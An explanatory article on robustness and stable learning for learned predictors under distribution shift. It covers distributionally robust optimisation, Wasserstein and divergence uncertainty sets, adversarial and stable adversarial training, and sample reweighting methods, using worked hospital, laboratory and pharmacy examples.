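# Robustness and stability as goals for learned predictors: withstanding perturbed data and matching the true model

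## What do robustness and stability mean for a learned predictor?

A learned predictor is a function that an algorithm fits to past examples to estimate an outcome Y from inputs X. In practice, new cases often come from a different probability distribution than those examples, although the usual theory assumes the distribution is the same. Researchers in statistics and machine learning pursue robustness and stability to address this problem. A robust predictor keeps its errors low when the data change. A stable predictor, in the sense used in stable learning, matches the relation that actually generates the outcome (the "true model"), in the hope that this relation will still hold when other patterns in the data disappear.

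In *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a tutorial at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cui and Zhang contrast the two goals on a single slide. Their motivating example is predicting cancer survival in a city hospital and a university hospital. In the hospital that supplies the training data, patients with higher incomes survive more often, so a model trained there will rely on income. In the other hospital, survival is much less related to income, and the same model predicts poorly, even though it may well have passed every check on held-out patients from the first hospital.

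### Environments, risk and shift

Each hospital is an environment, which *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) defines as a joint distribution of inputs and outcome. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the further examples of ten countries that each supply data and successive blocks of time in an economic series. The environments that matter also include ones without data, such as every remaining country and every future state of the economy.

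A predictor f has a risk in each environment e, its expected loss there. With squared error the risk is

R_e(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²],

where the expectation runs over the distribution of environment e. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training sample, which approximates the risk in the training environment and in no other. Bühlmann calls a prediction robust when it does well in the worst case, so the quantity to watch is the worst-case risk: the highest risk over some stated set of distributions, the uncertainty set.

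A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution the predictor is used on. Since the joint distribution factors into P(X) and P(Y | X), a shift can occur in either factor. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training on posts from one social media platform and testing on posts from another. Under conditional shift, P(Y | X) changes. The paper's example is news classification, where the same story can be labelled local or world news depending on where the newspaper is.

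Terms for these shifts vary. Many authors call a change in P(Y | X) "concept shift", and *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a foundation model for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in the inputs within each class when the class proportions stay fixed. The split is also incomplete, because a shift in P(Y | X) has no definite value where the new inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows. If the first hospital never treated anyone over ninety, its data provide no distribution of survival at ninety-five to compare with the second hospital's.

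Which kind of shift occurs also depends on what the analyst has measured. Cui and Zhang give no explanation, but one possibility is that income matters in the first hospital because it buys better treatment, while the second hospital treats everyone alike. In that case, moving from the first hospital to the second is a conditional shift for a model that has income but not treatment among its inputs. If the model also has treatment as an input, P(Y | X) is the same in both hospitals and only the mix of incomes and treatments differs, so the move is a covariate shift.

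### Spurious correlation

Income in the hospital case is a spurious correlate, another term with several meanings. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead judged a correlation by its relevance to the task, whether it generalised, whether a human would use it, or the harm it might do.

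The difference matters in practice, as Bell and Wang's example of the tides shows. Tidal range and brightness at night both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from nighttime brightness might do fairly well. A statistician would call this correlation spurious even though it is useful for forecasting. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use a definition better suited to prediction, in which a correlation is spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They imagine photographs of cows in which the background is green pasture 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both environments, but the difference in its strength is a sign that it may be spurious. Pooling and shuffling the photographs would erase that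 difference.

Cui and Zhang trace correlation to three sources. One is causation, as when summer raises ice-cream sales. Another is confounding, as when income affects both who is offered a financial product and who accepts it. The third is selection, as in a photo collection where most of the dogs happen to stand on grass. They count only causation as stable. Their list leaves out inputs that the outcome causes, such as a test result that reflects the severity of a disease. Such inputs are among the most tempting to give a predictor.

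### An example with one cause and one effect

A small model with such an input is enough to make most of the argument about robustness and stability concrete. It adapts an example by Arjovsky and colleagues; *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) has a version with the same structure. All variables have mean zero, and the noise terms ε and η are independent of each other and of X1:

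- X1 has variance 1.
- Y = X1 + ε, with Var ε = 1.
- X2 = Y + η, with Var η = τ.

For example, X1 could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and X2 a laboratory's reading of that severity. The number τ measures how imprecise the laboratory is. It is 1 in the training environment but may differ elsewhere. Changes in the laboratory cannot affect the true model, Y = X1 + ε.

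Take any linear predictor a₁X1 + a₂X2. Substituting the equations gives its error as

(1 − a₁ − a₂)X1 + (1 − a₂)ε − a₂η.

The first term only adds to the risk, and a predictor can remove it by letting the two coefficients sum to one. Writing b for the weight on X2 leaves the family (1 − b)X1 + bX2, with risk

(1 − b)² + b²τ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 1/(1 + τ). In training, τ = 1, so least squares gives b = 1/2 and a risk of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The causal predictor, which is the true model, uses only the direct cause X1, with its causal effect, so b = 0 and its training risk is 1, twice that of least squares.

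The gap arises because X2 contains ε, the part of Y that X1 cannot predict. The difference X2 − X1 equals ε + η, which is a noisy measurement of the ε that the causal predictor lacks. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) calls such variables "endogenously spurious". They help predict the noise in Y, and including them biases the estimate of the invariant relation however large the sample, whereas an irrelevant input would only add a little variance.

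How useful the reading is depends on τ. The table gives the risks of the two predictors in four environments, along with the risks of a third that always predicts zero, the mean of Y.

| Predictor | τ = 0 | τ = 1 (training) | τ = 3 | τ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares from training, b = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Causal predictor, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always zero | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

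A change in τ is a conditional shift for a predictor that uses both X1 and X2, because it changes the best prediction of Y from the two inputs. It does not change the distribution of Y given X1 alone.

### The contrast drawn in 2019

On the slide comparing the two goals, Cui and Zhang say that robustness concerns prediction performance across data perturbations, while stability is more about the true model. In the example, the robust choice of b is one that keeps the risk low over the values of τ that may occur, so it depends on those values and need not be zero. Stability requires b = 0 whatever the values of τ.

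As defined so far, robustness and stability differ in their aims. Cui and Zhang also claim that stability lays "more emphasis on Bias" and is "Sufficient for robustness". Neither claim follows from the definitions, and both need testing.

The remark about bias is hard to assess because Cui and Zhang do not specify which bias they mean, or whether emphasising it means removing it or tolerating it. In the example, "bias" could refer to either the error in the least squares coefficients or the causal predictor's extra training risk. Least squares estimates the coefficients as (1/2, 1/2) when the true ones are (1, 0), and more data will not correct this. The causal predictor has no such error, but its training risk is 0.5 higher.

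A year earlier, Bühlmann had given a reason to believe in sufficiency, which is that the causal coefficients minimise worst-case risk over arbitrarily strong perturbations that leave the mechanism behind Y unchanged. The table still suggests some caution, since the causal predictor has the higher risk of the two for every τ below 3. Cui and Zhang also seem to have had doubts about how close the connection is, since at the foot of the slide they call stable learning "a (intrinsic?) way to realize robust prediction".

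### The meanings of "stability"

Testing either claim requires a definition of stability, which the tutorial does little to provide. Within five slides, Cui and Zhang connect the word with low variance of accuracy across test distributions, with the true model, and with a principle from the statistician Bin Yu.

Yu (2013), in *Stability*, defines statistical stability as the robustness of conclusions to appropriate perturbations of the data. Applying this definition requires specifying the conclusion (an estimate, a prediction, a list of selected variables) and the perturbation, typically the removal or resampling of some observations. In Yu's main example, from neuroscience, she and her collaborators predicted brain activity, measured by fMRI in small volumes called voxels, from thousands of features of the film that a subject was watching. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that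 sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and chose the strength of its penalty by cross-validation, which uses the prediction error on held-out parts of the data. The predictions were good, but the selected features were too unreliable to interpret.

The remedy was a criterion of estimation stability. To compute it, one divides the data into blocks, fits the model with each block left out in turn, and measures how widely the fitted values scatter around their average, relative to the size of that average. Yu's procedure then picks the penalty at which the fits agree best, never allowing a larger model than cross-validation would. Across 2,088 voxels, the average model shrank from 58.8 features to 24.3, while the average correlation between predicted and observed signals fell only from 0.506 to 0.499. This is good evidence that a model can lose most of its features and still predict almost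 as well, but it isn't evidence about other environments, because every perturbation in the criterion reuses the same batch of data.

In the running example, resampling one environment reveals little about others. With 10,000 training cases, the standard error of the least-squares weight on X2 is 0.005. If we leave out a tenth of the data or draw a fresh sample from the same laboratory, b is still about one half. The estimate is stable in Yu's sense under these perturbations, yet it puts half its weight on a variable that the true model does not contain. Yu also allows wider perturbations, such as replicating the experiment on new data, and a replication in a different laboratory would expose the problem. Whether a stability check detects the problem therefore depends on which perturbation is chosen.

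Yu also uses "stability" in a sense very close to robustness. She cites a classic textbook of robust statistics, the study of procedures that tolerate departures from an assumed error distribution. The textbook describes robustness theories as stability theories of inference. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) presents stability as a generalisation of robustness. On this reading, Cui and Zhang's contrast between the two would make little sense. This is one reason to keep Yu's principle separate from theirs, even though they quote hers directly after drawing the contrast.

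Learning theory has a narrower notion, algorithmic stability, which is a property of the learning algorithm. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces its use as a foundation for cross-validation to work by Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines uniform stability as the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause, over all training sets and test points. A small value guarantees a small expected gap between the error on the training data and the error on new data, so uniform stability has become a standard tool for proving that learning generalises. The guarantee covers only new data from the same distribution, so an algorithm with excellent uniform stability may still produce a predictor that fails in the second hospital.

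The stable-learning papers mostly use two other meanings, and they tend to use both at once. One is even performance across environments. Kuang and colleagues compute a predictor's error in each environment and define the stability error as the standard deviation of those errors. They present this as a definition of Yu's stability, but it measures something else. They keep the predictor fixed and change the environment, whereas Yu perturbs the data and observes how the conclusions change.

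The other meaning is agreement with the true model. Kuang and colleagues divide the inputs into stable features S, such as the ears and whiskers that identify a cat, and noisy features V, which are only correlated with S or with the outcome. Their central assumption is that one function P(y | s) gives the probability of the outcome in every environment, and that V adds no information about the outcome once S is known. They propose estimating that function to achieve even performance across environments.

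*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019), which both tutorial authors co-wrote, similarly states the goal first as "uniformly small error on any data point" and then as estimating the true coefficients as accurately as possible. Its method pursues the second goal by giving the training examples unequal weights. The first goal is already a form of robustness, because it limits the worst-case error, and is not really about evenness either. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (2020) reports errors in the estimated parameters alongside average error and stability error.

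The causal predictor in the table matches the true model and also has the same risk, 1, in every column. A predictor can have either property without the other. The predictor that always says zero has learned nothing, yet its risk is 2 in every column, so it has what *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) calls risk invariance, the same risk in every environment. If the noise in Y also varies, with Var ε = 1 in one environment and 4 in another, the causal predictor's risk is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, although its coefficients are exactly right in both. Kuang and colleagues rule out this change by assuming a fixed P(y | s), but risk can still vary under that assumption. With a yes-or-no outcome, some values of s leave the answer close to a coin toss and others nearly settle it, so an environment with more of the hard cases will show a higher error even if the predictor uses the exact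 P(y | s).

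## How is a predictor trained to withstand perturbed data?

The standard approach is to minimise the worst-case risk instead of the average training loss. This is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and it turns training into a minimax problem:

min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)].

Here U is the uncertainty set and Q is any distribution in it. If U contains only the training distribution, DRO reduces to ordinary training.

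In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work mostly used sets like Scarf's, which contain every distribution with certain moments. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always include implausible ones. Later researchers turned to "balls", which contain every distribution within some radius of the training data.

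The analyst first chooses U. An algorithm then finds the worst distribution in U for the current predictor and refits the predictor to it. It repeats both steps until the predictor stops changing. In the laboratory example, suppose we know that τ, the variance of the laboratory's error, never exceeds 3. For a predictor that puts weight b on the laboratory's reading, the risk (1 − b)² + b²τ is highest at τ = 3, and refitting at that value gives b = 1/4. The worst-case risk is then 0.75, compared with 1 for both least squares and the causal predictor. The training risk is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for least squares.

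Analysts rarely know so precisely what can change, so most of the literature uses more generic sets.

### Reweighting the training cases

One generic set contains every distribution we can get by reweighting the training cases within some limit. Each case i has a weight rᵢ, the weights average 1, and a φ-divergence measures how unequal they are. The chi-square divergence is the average of (rᵢ − 1)², and a chi-square ball contains all weightings for which this average is at most δ.

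The worst weighting in this ball has a simple formula, which Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give for groups of cases and which also holds for single ones. As long as no weight would turn negative,

worst-case loss = mean loss + √δ × standard deviation of the loss.

Suppose a predictor has a loss of 1 on 90% of cases and 5 on the other 10%. Its mean loss is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With δ = 0.25, the worst-case loss is 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.0. This worst case weights each hard case by 2.5 and each easy case by 0.83, so hard cases make up 25% of the total weight.

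Suppose another predictor has a loss of 1.6 on every case. Ordinary training favours the first predictor, because its average loss of 1.4 is lower. But reweighting the cases cannot raise a loss that is the same on all of them, so the second predictor has the lower worst-case loss, and DRO selects it.

In this example, the choice of δ matters only up to δ = 9. At that value the worst weighting puts everything on the hard cases and the worst-case loss is 5, so a larger δ changes nothing. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) shows a similar result for a more general class of divergence balls, where any distribution confined to the points with the highest loss is a worst case beyond a certain radius.

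Reweighting can represent both covariate shift and conditional shift, because the weights may depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. In the hospital example, doubling the weight of high-income patients who died would weaken the link between income and survival. But reweighting usually can't add new kinds of case. If the first hospital has no patients over ninety, neither does any distribution in the ball. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, see this as a serious limit on robustness.

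### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with a divergence ball just returns a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution.

The clearest case is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Since every mistake has the same loss, the worst weighting depends only on how many mistakes a classifier makes. With δ = 0.25, an error rate of 10% becomes 25% in the worst case (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3), and an error rate of 20% becomes 40%. So the classifier that makes fewer mistakes in training also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst-case error reaches 100%.

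In practice, people train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. For a broad class of substitutes, Hu and colleagues show that some robust solution makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. The proof assumes that the distribution is known exactly and the model can represent any function. With finite data and a limited model, they show only that a robust solution is also a stationary point of an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. That solution can differ from the usual classifier, but mostly in being more sensitive to outliers.

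DRO may still be useful for regression, where squared error is both the training loss and the final measure of success. A steeper loss may give real robustness in this setting, although outliers are still a danger.

The theorems assume that every case can be weighted separately, so Hu and colleagues propose having the user sort the training cases into groups, with all cases in a group sharing a weight. The mix of groups can then change while the distribution inside each group stays the same. The worst-case risk becomes the overall risk plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group risks, so training with this version of DRO also rewards similar performance across groups. If the groups are environments, this standard deviation is close to the stability error that Kuang and colleagues use.

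Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight data sets, reweighting the classes in the held-out data in the least favourable way. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, ordinary training and case-by-case DRO both had an error of 30.4% under this reweighting, compared with 19.1% for group weights. Without any shift, group weights raised the error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Group weights beat ordinary training under the shift on seven of the eight data sets. However, the test used the same groups and the same δ as the training, so these results are for cases where the analyst has guessed the shift correctly.

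The best-known method of this type, group DRO, minimises the highest risk across predefined groups. The choice of groups alone determines which shifts it can represent. If the groups combine high or low income with survival or death, changing their proportions changes how income relates to survival, which is what happens between the two hospitals. If the groups are age bands, group DRO may miss that shift completely. It also ignores changes inside a group, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds a further uncertainty set within each group.

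### Moving the training cases

In a Wasserstein ball, the cases themselves can change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is based on how far, on average, probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Distributions in the ball can therefore include patients unlike any in the data, such as patients over ninety if the radius is large enough.

The worst case is easy to find for linear regression with squared error. Suppose only the inputs can move, and the root-mean-square distance they move is at most ρ. Moving an input by a distance d changes the prediction a₁X1 + a₂X2 by at most d√(a₁² + a₂²). The most damaging plan moves each input in the direction that makes its existing error bigger, and moves it further when that error is already large. The result is

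worst-case root-mean-square error = √R(a) + ρ√(a₁² + a₂²),

where R(a) is the training risk. This means that withstanding every movement up to ρ amounts to paying a penalty for large coefficients. Kuhn and colleagues point to a wider pattern here, since many of the penalties that machine learning already uses have a robustness interpretation.

Wen and Yang note that exact solutions for Wasserstein balls usually need convexity, which deep neural networks lack. Common approximations can include many distributions inconsistent with the data, which makes the predictor too cautious.

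Adversarial training applies the same idea to one input at a time. With images, for example, the algorithm alters each training image in several small steps that increase the loss, keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. It then updates the model on the altered image with the original label. This is equivalent to using an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits how far every case can move, whereas the ball above limits only an average across cases.

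Limiting how far each case's data can move makes sense for bounded measurement noise or small deliberate tampering. It is much less suitable for a change in the proportion of rich and poor patients, because the limit keeps any one patient's income from moving far enough to make a poor patient rich or a rich patient poor. Adversarial training also assumes that the original label is still right after the input changes. This is reasonable when a few pixels are altered, but less so when the change affects a cause of the outcome.

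### Over-pessimism

A ball limits the size of a shift but doesn't describe how the shift comes about. As a result, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, a ball large enough to contain the relevant shifts may also contain impossible ones, while a smaller ball may leave out relevant ones.

If the noise in the laboratory example is normally distributed and shifts are measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another φ-divergence, then raising τ from 1 to 3 is a shift of size 0.45. But a ball of that radius also contains a distribution in which everyone's illness is 0.95 units worse than their exposure to the toxin implies. This cannot happen in the example, because the mechanism behind Y never changes, yet a predictor trained on the whole ball must guard against it.

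The problem gets worse with more variables. *Causality-oriented robustness* gives an example in which all the test environments lie in one direction from the training data. A ball around the training data that is large enough to include the furthest environment extends just as far in every other direction, so DRO protects against many more distributions than necessary.

Too much protection against perturbed data can leave a predictor hardly worth using. In the laboratory example, the Wasserstein penalty shrinks both coefficients as ρ grows, and both are zero once ρ reaches about 1.58. The predictor then always outputs zero, and its risk is twice the causal predictor's in every environment.

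*Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in a simulated two-class task. Confidence was measured as the average probability a classifier gave to the class it predicted, so 0.5 means it rated both classes equally likely. With Wasserstein DRO, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 10 lowered confidence from 0.702 to 0.504 and accuracy from 0.765 to 0.361.

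### Making stable variables costly to move

Liu and colleagues (a group that includes Cui) argue that the trouble lies in treating all inputs alike. If an adversarial step changes a stable variable, the outcome ought to change with it, but the algorithm keeps the old outcome. The model then learns from cases that contradict the true relation. Their alternative, stable adversarial training, makes stable variables more expensive to move than unstable ones. Moving an input from x to x′ costs

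Σⱼ wⱼ²(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²,

where every weight wⱼ is at least 1 and the smallest is exactly 1. A large weight protects a variable from perturbation.

In the laboratory example, we can set the cost of moving X1, the cause, so high that it never moves. The penalty then becomes ρ|a₂|, which affects only the weight on the laboratory's reading. The table compares this with a ball that treats the two inputs equally. Training still uses τ = 1.

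| Radius ρ | Equal costs: weights on X1, X2 | Risk at τ = 1, τ = 9 | X1 fixed: weights on X1, X2 | Risk at τ = 1, τ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 2.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 2.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.59, 2.06 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.64, 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.21, 0.35 | 0.74, 1.72 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1.6 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

When changes to both inputs are penalized equally, training against perturbations in the ball shrinks the weight on the cause faster than the weight on the unstable input. If we instead hold the cause, X1, fixed, training reaches the causal predictor at ρ = 1 and stays there as ρ grows. The robust method recovers the true model in this example only because we specified which input to protect.

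In practice the analyst doesn't know which inputs are stable, so Liu and colleagues learn the perturbation weights from several training environments. Their algorithm perturbs the inputs under the current weights and updates the model on the perturbed data. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss across the environments plus a multiple of the largest difference in loss between any two, and repeats. If relying on a variable makes performance uneven across environments, the weights change so that the next round perturbs that variable relatively more.

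This works only if the training environments differ in the right way. If every laboratory in the training data were equally precise, no gap would appear, and nothing would mark X2 as unstable. Liu and colleagues also prove that their uncertainty set is smaller than the equal-cost one, which follows almost immediately because raising costs can only remove distributions from the set. The learned weights determine whether the right distributions are removed.

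Like Kuang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues assume that unstable variables add no information about Y once the stable ones are known. An effect of Y, such as the laboratory's reading, violates this assumption. The method still does well in simulations that include such effects, so it may work under a weaker assumption. One simulation had five stable inputs and five effects of Y, and the effects were much noisier at test time than in training. In the noisiest environment, the error was 0.824 for ordinary training, 1.165 for equal-cost Wasserstein DRO and 0.458 for stable adversarial training. In the first training environment, stable adversarial training had the highest error of the three, at 0.324 against 0.281 for ordinary training.

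They found a similar trade-off with house prices in King County, in the United States. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on six construction periods running up to 2015. Stable adversarial training had the lowest average error and the smallest spread in error across periods. Its advantage came from houses built long after the training ones, while equal-cost DRO did better in the first two periods, where the shift was slight.

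### Choosing the set and its size

After learning the costs, one must still choose the radius, and theory offers limited help with this choice. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Such guarantees concern overfitting to a finite sample, but a real difference between two hospitals doesn't shrink when the first hospital collects more data.

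Li and colleagues instead bound the excess risk in the environment where the predictor will be used. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the bound is

L × (distance from the ball to the target distribution) + penalty(r) + terms that do not depend on r,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. The penalty is the amount by which the worst distribution in the ball raises the loss of the best predictor for the training distribution. Increasing r brings the ball closer to the target but raises the penalty. Once the ball contains the target, a larger radius can only make the bound worse.

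If we know the size of the shift but not its direction, we can set the radius r to that size. Li and colleagues find that a method called robust satisficing can have the better bound if we know the direction but badly underestimate the size. The analyst states an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the method limits how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. These findings compare upper bounds, which may differ from the actual errors, but simulations of a newsvendor with two products support them.

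Often we know neither the size nor the direction of the perturbation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* notes that many choices of radius, the limit on how large a shift the predictor is trained to withstand, are heuristic or even arbitrary. It proposes using the training data to choose the radius. The procedure orders the examples in each group along a line, with similar ones close together, and divides the line into fifths. It holds out the fifth at each end in turn and picks the radius that gives the best accuracy on minority groups. This seems better than guessing, but it can only calibrate the radius to variation already in the training data.

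Other recent work changes the shape of the set. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) trains the transport cost, much as stable adversarial training does. Wen and Yang build their set from generative models, which produce data resembling the training data. They search over the model's parameters for the most damaging distribution, but require the model to still reconstruct the training data well. The set can therefore include new kinds of case without including everything nearby. Yang and colleagues use causal assumptions to decide which shifts matter, and their method includes reweighting cases according to the value the predictor gives them.

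Combining several sources of data can also shrink the set of distributions. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) build one ball around each source and keep only the distributions that lie in all the balls. For example, a small community hospital with few records could use this method to draw on those of a large academic centre. The type of ball can suit the flaws of each source, such as an ∞-Wasserstein ball for bounded measurement noise or a total variation ball for outliers.

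The intersection is less conservative than a single set that pools or encloses the sources, but it is hard to compute. For some Wasserstein balls, even checking whether the intersection is empty is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Şen and colleagues therefore use an approximation that handles each ball separately and links them through a few constraints. When they trained a classifier from noisy summary statistics, the approximation roughly halved the excess loss compared with using one source's set alone. The analyst still has to choose a radius for every source, and if any radius is too small, the intersection will exclude the distribution the predictor is used on.

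## How does stable learning try to recover the true model?

Stable learning usually works from a single training environment, whereas stable adversarial training needs several to find out which inputs to protect. Stable learning methods weight the training cases so that the inputs become independent of each other, then fit an ordinary model to the weighted cases. An input with no effect of its own on the outcome should then get a coefficient of zero.

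DRO also reweights cases, but its worst-case weights depend on the outcome because they follow the current predictor's losses. Stable learning mostly computes its weights from the inputs alone. Such weights change P(X) but leave P(Y | X) as it was in training, so they cannot correct for a change in P(Y | X).

### The assumptions

The analyst doesn't know which inputs are stable features (S) and which are noisy ones (V). Kuang and colleagues assume that P(y | s) is fixed and that there are no unobserved confounders, meaning that nothing outside the data affects both the outcome and an input.

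The hospital example shows why this is needed. Suppose income affects survival only because it buys better treatment. Income is then a noisy input as long as the records include treatment. If the records omit treatment, income helps predict survival even among patients whose records are otherwise identical, and how much it helps varies between hospitals.

Kuang and colleagues allow S and V to be unrelated, S to cause V, or V to cause S, but their diagrams don't include an input that the outcome causes, such as the laboratory reading.

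The last assumption is overlap. The inputs are yes-or-no, and each must have some chance of taking either value, whatever the values of the others. If only patients under fifty received a new drug, no weighting of the records could separate the effect of the drug from the effect of age.

Kuang and colleagues concede that, under these assumptions, ordinary regression is enough when there are a few discrete inputs and plenty of data. But when many inputs matter and data are limited, the Lasso leaves out some inputs that matter, and the ones it keeps absorb part of the missing effects. How much they absorb depends on the correlations in the training data, which may be different elsewhere.

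### From one treatment to every input

The weighting idea comes from causal inference, where the usual task is to estimate the effect of one treatment from records of people who were not assigned to it at random. Cui and Zhang give a small example with three groups of people:

| Group | Treated | Untreated | Treated, after weighting | Untreated, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
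| B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 8 | 32 | 40 | 40 |

Most of the untreated people come from group C and most of the treated people from group B, so comparing their average outcomes would mix the effect of treatment with differences between the groups. Weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the treatment they got corrects for this. In group A that probability is 0.7 for the treated, so 7 treated people count as 10. After weighting, the treated and untreated have the same mix of groups. Any remaining difference in outcomes is due to the treatment, provided the groups capture every confounder.

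This requires a model of who gets treated, and that model may be wrong. Direct balancing avoids the model by searching for weights that make the averages of the other variables equal in the treated and untreated groups.

A prediction problem has no single treatment, and the analyst doesn't know which inputs have effects at all. Global balancing, the method of Kuang and colleagues, therefore treats every input in turn as the treatment and all the others as possible confounders, and looks for one set of weights that works for all of them. It minimises

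Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ (weighted mean of xₖ where xⱼ = 1 − weighted mean of xₖ where xⱼ = 0)².

When this sum is zero, every pair of inputs is independent in the weighted data. Kuang and colleagues prove that weighting each case by 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability of its combination of input values, makes the sum approach zero as the data grow. Every combination then has the same total weight, so the inputs are independent jointly as well as in pairs. Under their assumptions, only the stable inputs remain correlated with the outcome, so a logistic regression on the weighted cases should rely on those inputs.

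These ideal weights require every combination of inputs to occur in the data. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement, called overlap, is a strong assumption, since even 20 yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations. To make balancing easier, one version of their method first compresses the inputs with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter description. They also bound the risk when balance is imperfect, with a term that grows with the remaining dependence. But the bound applies to risk under the balanced distribution, so it doesn't directly limit the error in a second hospital.

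Cui and Zhang say that the partial effect found this way can be regarded as a causal effect. But balancing on every other input also holds constant any input through which the one being studied acts, so if income affects the outcome only through medical treatment, its estimated effect is zero. That is the right answer for stable prediction, since the link between income and treatment is what differs between the hospitals. Holding an input constant does distort the estimated effects of the causes if that input is a consequence of the outcome, such as a symptom.

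### Why a limited model uses an unstable input

The later methods focus on misspecification, where the fitted model cannot represent the true relation. Suppose a pharmacy records each dose as S = −1 (too low), 0 (correct) or 1 (too high), all equally common. Any wrong dose causes harm, so harm is Y = S². The pharmacy's software also flags possible errors, setting V = 1 with probability 0.8 if the dose is wrong and 0.2 if it is correct. The flag has no effect on harm.

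A linear model in S and V cannot represent S². The correlation between S and Y is zero, because doses that are too low cancel those that are too high. The flag's covariance with Y is 0.133 and its variance is 0.24, so least squares gives it a coefficient of 0.133/0.24 = 0.56. The fitted model gives the dose a coefficient of zero and predicts 0.89 for flagged prescriptions and 0.33 for the rest, which are the actual rates of harm in those groups.

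Suppose a second pharmacy uses the same software but reverses the flag's coding, so that 1 means the dose passed the check. This swaps the probabilities of V. Doses still cause harm in the same way, so this is a covariate shift.

| Model | Coefficient on V | Error in training | Error with V's probabilities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in S and V | 0.56 | 0.148 | 0.457 |
| The same, with cases weighted so that S and V are independent | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
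| Linear in S, V and S² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting raises the training error by half and more than halves the error in the second pharmacy. It can reduce the error there even without a complete swap. If V equals 1 with probability q for wrong doses and 1 − q for correct ones, the weighted model has the lower error when q is below about 0.66.

The last row uses no weights and still does better than either. Once the model contains S², the flag adds nothing to the prediction, so least squares gives it a coefficient near zero. More generally, a covariate shift doesn't change the best prediction of Y from X, so a model with enough flexibility and data to learn that prediction over the whole range of inputs doesn't need stable learning to cope with the shift. The argument for weighting is that analysts rarely know which terms their model is missing.

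### Removing correlation pair by pair

*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* assumes that the outcome is a linear function of S, plus a nonlinear part g(S) (S² in the pharmacy example), plus noise, and that the analyst fits a linear model that omits g(S). If V correlates with g(S), the least-squares coefficient on V is biased, and this in turn biases the other coefficients.

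The paper's remedy, decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), extends global balancing to continuous inputs by choosing weights that bring the weighted covariance of every pair of inputs close to zero. Many sets of weights can do this, so the method also restricts how much the weights vary. DWR learns the weights and the regression coefficients together, alternating between small updates to each, instead of learning the weights first and then running weighted least squares.

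In the joint version, each weight multiplies a squared error, so the algorithm can also lower its objective by shifting weight towards cases it already predicts well, which is the opposite of what DRO does. A cap on the average squared weight limits this shift.

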